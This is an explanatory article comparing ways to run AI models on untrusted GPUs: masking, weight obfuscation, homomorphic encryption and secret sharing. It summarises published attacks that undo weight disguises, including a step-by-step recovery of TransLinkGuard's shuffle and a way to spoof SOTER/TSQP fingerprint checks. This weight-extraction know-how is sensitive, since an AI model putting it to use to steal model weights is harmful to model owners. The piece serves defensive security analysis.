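A GPU can do useful work on data it can't read, but no published method is both secure and fast enough for the largest AI models. The idea is to treat the GPU as untrusted and send it only disguised or encrypted data, so that a trojan has no plaintext to copy. (A gateway, by contrast, encrypts data only as it leaves the GPU.) There are four main approaches:

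| Approach | Are the weights hidden? | Is the user's data hidden? | Who must not collude | Practical for the largest models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the inputs | No | Yes | The GPU and the trusted CPU | No, because making new masks is slow |
| Disguising the weights | Only partly | In some designs | The GPU and the trusted CPU | No, because attackers have undone several disguises |
| Homomorphic encryption | Usually not | Yes | The GPU and whoever holds the key | No, because it is thousands of times slower |
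| Secret sharing | Yes, if the owner splits them too | Yes | The GPUs that hold the shares | Not yet, because the GPUs must exchange too much data |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that hardware-protected environments are currently the only pragmatic way to protect language models in use.

An owner who distrusts the GPU could also run the whole model on a CPU. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 4 billion parameters ran about 14 times slower in an Intel TDX virtual machine than on an unprotected GPU. A method for using an untrusted GPU is worthwhile only if it is faster than running the whole model on the CPU.

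### How does masking hide the input?

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying activations, x, by a matrix of weights, W. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, proposed a way for a trusted CPU to give this work to an untrusted GPU:

1. Before a request arrives, the CPU picks a random mask, r, and computes Wr.
2. When the input x arrives, the CPU sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns W(x + r).
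4. The CPU subtracts Wr, which leaves Wx.

For example, suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let x = (4, 5) and r = (60, 33).

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The CPU sends x + r | (64, 38) |
| The GPU returns W(x + r) | (65, 77) |
| The CPU subtracts Wr | (52, 58) |
| Result, Wx | (13, 19) |

A random r makes every value of x + r equally likely, whatever x is, so the GPU gets no information about x. But the CPU must use each mask r only once, because reusing one would reveal the difference between two inputs, as repeating an IV does in AES-GCM.

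Masking does not protect the weights, because the GPU needs W in plaintext to do the multiplication, so a trojan could copy the whole model. Masking suits a user with private data who wants to run a model with public weights, but not an owner who wants to keep the weights secret.

It is also much slower than an unprotected GPU. On image-recognition networks, Slalom processed inputs 4 to 11 times as fast as a protected CPU alone, while an unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as that CPU. These figures leave out step 1, which takes as much CPU work as computing Wx directly. Tramèr and Boneh suggest doing this step in quiet periods between requests, but a busy server has few quiet periods.

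Language models add another difficulty, because their attention layers multiply activations by other activations. If the CPU masks both q and k, the product is:

(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs

The CPU can compute rs in advance, but qs and rk depend on the user's data.

*SpliTEE* adds noise based on differential privacy, which limits what an observer can learn but doesn't hide the data completely. In one test, generating 800 tokens took up to 36 seconds, compared with almost 83 seconds on the protected CPU alone.

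### Can the CPU disguise the weights too?

The CPU could hide W by adding a random matrix R of the same size. The GPU would then compute (W + R)x, and the CPU would subtract Rx. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this secure but self-defeating, because computing Rx takes as much work as computing Wx. The CPU can't compute Rx in advance because it doesn't yet know x.

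Researchers have therefore tried disguises that are cheaper to remove. Zhou and colleagues sort them into four types, each of which leaves something visible:

| Disguise | What the CPU does | What an attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffles the matrix's columns | The columns themselves, in a different order |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | The ratios between the numbers in a column |
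| Sparse mask | Adds random numbers to a few entries | All the other entries |
| Low-rank mask | Adds a matrix built from a few random vectors | The part of the weights that those vectors can't affect |

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a system called SOTER that multiplies a layer's weights by one secret number, sends the input to the GPU in plaintext, and divides the result by the same number. A trojan could copy the input and the scaled weights, which differ from the real weights only by that one factor.

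SOTER and another system, TSQP, also check the GPU's results. The CPU mixes real inputs with test inputs, called fingerprints, whose results it can compute with little work. This can catch a GPU that returns false results, but not one that only copies data.

Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, undoes the disguises used by TSQP and two other recent schemes. The attacker compares the disguised weights with those of the public model the owner started from, then uses a small amount of training data to build a copy with similar accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It wouldn't work in this form against a company that trained its model from scratch, because the attacker would have no public model to compare against.

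One of the other two schemes, ArrowCloak, adds a shared mask to the weights because an earlier attack had defeated simple shuffling. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke ArrowCloak with a separate attack that exploits the mask's low-rank structure. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that resists Collapse, but they have not tested it against an attack designed to break it and don't claim that it is secure in general.

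### What did the February 2026 attack break?

Saini and colleagues found a flaw that an attacker can exploit without a public model. They mainly targeted a design like TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights while the CPU masks some of the activations and shuffles them to match.

The safest version of this design creates a new random mask every time. But when Saini and colleagues ran LLaMA-3 8B this way with a 128-token prompt, the first word of the reply took 187 seconds. A faster version took 3.61 seconds. It stores a few secret vectors, n₁ to n₁₀, along with their precomputed effects, and combines them to make each mask:

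m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α₁₀n₁₀

The coefficients α change each time, but the ten vectors don't. Each mask is a list of 14,336 numbers, yet all the masks lie in the same ten-dimensional space. An attacker who controls everything outside the trusted CPU can use this to recover the shuffle:

1. The attacker gives the CPU activations that are all zeros, so the CPU sends back only a shuffled mask. Eleven or twelve of these are enough to identify the ten-dimensional space.
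2. The attacker builds a mathematical filter that removes anything in that space.
3. The attacker sends activations with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. After filtering out the mask, the attacker can tell where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for all 14,336 positions reveals the whole shuffle.

The attacker can then put the weights back in order. Recovering one layer's secrets took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion parameters. At that rate, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The recovered model matched the original's score on a maths test and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

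Storing more vectors, or using a random selection of them for each mask, delayed the attack but didn't stop it. The attack requires choosing the values that reach the CPU. A malicious GPU could do this by returning false results, but a trojan that only copies data could not.

The attack does not affect all designs equally:

- **TransLinkGuard with reused vectors.** The attack recovers the weights completely. Saini and colleagues showed this in a simulation of the protocol, not on a commercial product.
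- **SOTER and TSQP.** It defeats their checks on the GPU's answers, because their fingerprints also come from a small fixed set. The attacker can recognise the fingerprints, answer those correctly and falsify everything else. It does not recover these systems' weights.
- **Designs that use each mask once.** Slalom's input masking still works, as does the slow version of TransLinkGuard.

### How much does homomorphic encryption cost?

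Homomorphic encryption lets a GPU add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. For example, adding encryptions of 2 and 3 gives an encryption of 5, which only the key holder can read. A trojan would get only ciphertext, even if every GPU in the data centre had one. The key could stay on the user's computer or in a CVM.

The systems below use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext. CKKS is slow partly because a ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications before the GPU must refresh it with a time-consuming operation called bootstrapping. The GPU can only add, multiply and rearrange encrypted numbers, so it also spends time approximating functions such as softmax.

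Memory is also a problem. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the weights of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, take up 112 terabytes in the form CKKS needs, and compressed them to 982 gigabytes.

Costs have fallen quickly. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, ran the model on a single GPU in September. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported faster results in November by dividing the work better among several GPUs. The table shows how long each system took to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B:

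| System | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Eight H100s | 62 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Eight B200s | 43 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| No encryption (Jayashankar and colleagues) | One H100 | 0.03 seconds |

Even You and colleagues' H100 result uses about 6,700 times as much GPU time as the unencrypted model:

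(8 × 25.3) / 0.03 ≈ 6,700

Those times cover only reading the prompt. To write a reply, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) needed just under 100 seconds per token with Llama-3-8B. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) took 33 seconds per token with the similar-sized Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s, but encrypted only the last 128 of 4,096 prompt tokens.

In systems like the one by Yu and colleagues, the user's computer has to stay online to decrypt the scores, choose each token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat (2026) avoid this by having the server choose tokens under encryption (*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*). With GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, each token took 544 seconds on an H100. They estimate that for Llama-3-8B, bootstrapping alone would take about 26 minutes per token.

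All these systems encrypt the user's data but leave the weights in plaintext on the server, so a trojan could still steal the model. Fan and colleagues say explicitly that they don't protect the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that an owner can encrypt the weights instead. However, the activations would then be encrypted too from the first layer onward, so later layers would multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. Park and colleagues write that this takes much more computation than multiplying ciphertexts by plaintext weights.

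If time scaled in proportion to parameter count, the system built by You and colleagues would take about 53 minutes on eight H100s to read a 128-token prompt with a trillion-parameter model, even with the weights in plaintext. Homomorphic encryption is more realistic for smaller models and jobs that don't need quick results. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest uses such as analysing genetic data or searching legal documents.

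### Could two GPUs each hold part of the secret?

Secret sharing splits each number into random-looking parts called shares. Modulo 101, for example, an owner could split 13 into 70 and 44, because 70 + 44 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 101. Either share alone reveals nothing about the original number. If the owner splits both the weights and the activations between two GPUs, a trojan in one of them gets only random numbers.

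Adding shared numbers is easy, because each GPU adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder. If W = W₁ + W₂ and x = x₁ + x₂, then:

Wx = W₁x₁ + W₁x₂ + W₂x₁ + W₂x₂

The two middle terms combine shares from different GPUs. To compute them safely, a trusted dealer first picks a random matrix A and a random vector b, and gives each GPU a share of A, b and Ab. The GPUs then work out D = W − A and e = x − b together. They can reveal D and e to each other, because A and b hide the real values. The product becomes:

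Wx = De + Db + Ae + Ab

Each GPU can now compute its share of the answer. The dealer must not collude with either GPU, because anyone who knows A and b can recover W and x from D and e. A CVM could act as the dealer, but it would have to do a matrix multiplication to prepare Ab.

Steps such as comparisons and softmax need more communication. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), which applies secret sharing to a small medical model, points out that sending the data takes a minimum amount of time, however fast the GPUs are.

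Jayashankar and colleagues cite BOLT, a system that combines homomorphic encryption with computation shared between two parties. BOLT took 91 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base, a small language model, over a local network. Their own homomorphic system took 8.8 seconds on eight B200s. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses a newer method with one GPU on each of two servers, but each run needs its own set of precomputed keys, which adds preparation time and storage.

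Memory would also be a problem for the largest models. If each share is a 64-bit number, a trillion-parameter model takes up 8 terabytes on each side, compared with 2 terabytes in total for ordinary two-byte weights.

*FuseFSS* assumes that both parties follow the protocol but may try to learn from the data they receive. This fits a trojan that only copies data. The greater risk is that both GPUs have one, since an attacker who collected both shares could add them to recover the plaintext. The *FuseFSS* tests used two GPUs of the same model, which would offer little protection against a trojan in the shared design.

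An owner would need GPUs from different designers, preferably in servers run by different operators. Even then, an attacker at a foundry that made both chips might be able to alter both. Splitting the data among more GPUs helps if recovering it requires every share. Some schemes, such as the Shamir method described in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), let any large enough group of shares recover the data. The owner must then ensure that no single supplier or foundry made GPUs that together hold that many shares.
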